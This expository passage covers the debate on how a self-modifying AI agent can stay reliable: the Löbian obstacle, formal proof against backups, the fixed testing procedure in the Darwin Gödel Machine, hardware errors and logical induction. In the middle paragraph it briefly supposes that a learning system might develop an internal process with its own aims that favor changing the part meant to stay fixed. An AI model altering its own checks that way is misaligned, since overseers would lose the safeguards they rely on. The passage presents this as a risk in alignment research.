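The dispute is partly about how much confidence a self-modifying agent needs. One defender considers a copy of a human brain, running on a computer, that makes a billion changes to itself using ordinary judgment. He expects that it would either break or end up with very different values, unless it realized how careful it had to be and made far fewer changes. To have a 90% chance of making a billion changes without a serious mistake, it would need the chance of a serious mistake in each change to be about one in ten billion.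 Formal proof is the only method he knows that could give that much confidence.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that the agent can't recover from a mistake. A copy that kept backups and tested each change could undo many of its mistakes, as programmers do. Backups would help less if a change damaged the copy's judgment, because the copy might not recognize the change as a mistake.

A different objection is that an agent could become very capable while one part of it never changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the programs rewrite themselves but not the procedure that tests them. If the fixed part decides which changes to accept, no version has to prove that its successor's whole way of reasoning is sound. Those who think the problem still matters reply that we may not know what a learning system contains. It might develop an internal process whose own aims favor changing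 the part we meant to keep fixed.

Real hardware also makes mistakes, so no physical program can be certain that its proofs are correct. Critics conclude that neither the obstacle nor the logical systems that avoid it apply to real machines. Defenders agreed early on that a real agent would have to reason with probabilities, but said that nobody yet had a good theory of probabilities for mathematical statements. Logical induction has since supplied much of that theory. At least one researcher on tiling has now lost interest in the logical version, because results about expected utility seem strong enough and their assumptions look less suspicious. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter when agents have to cooperate.
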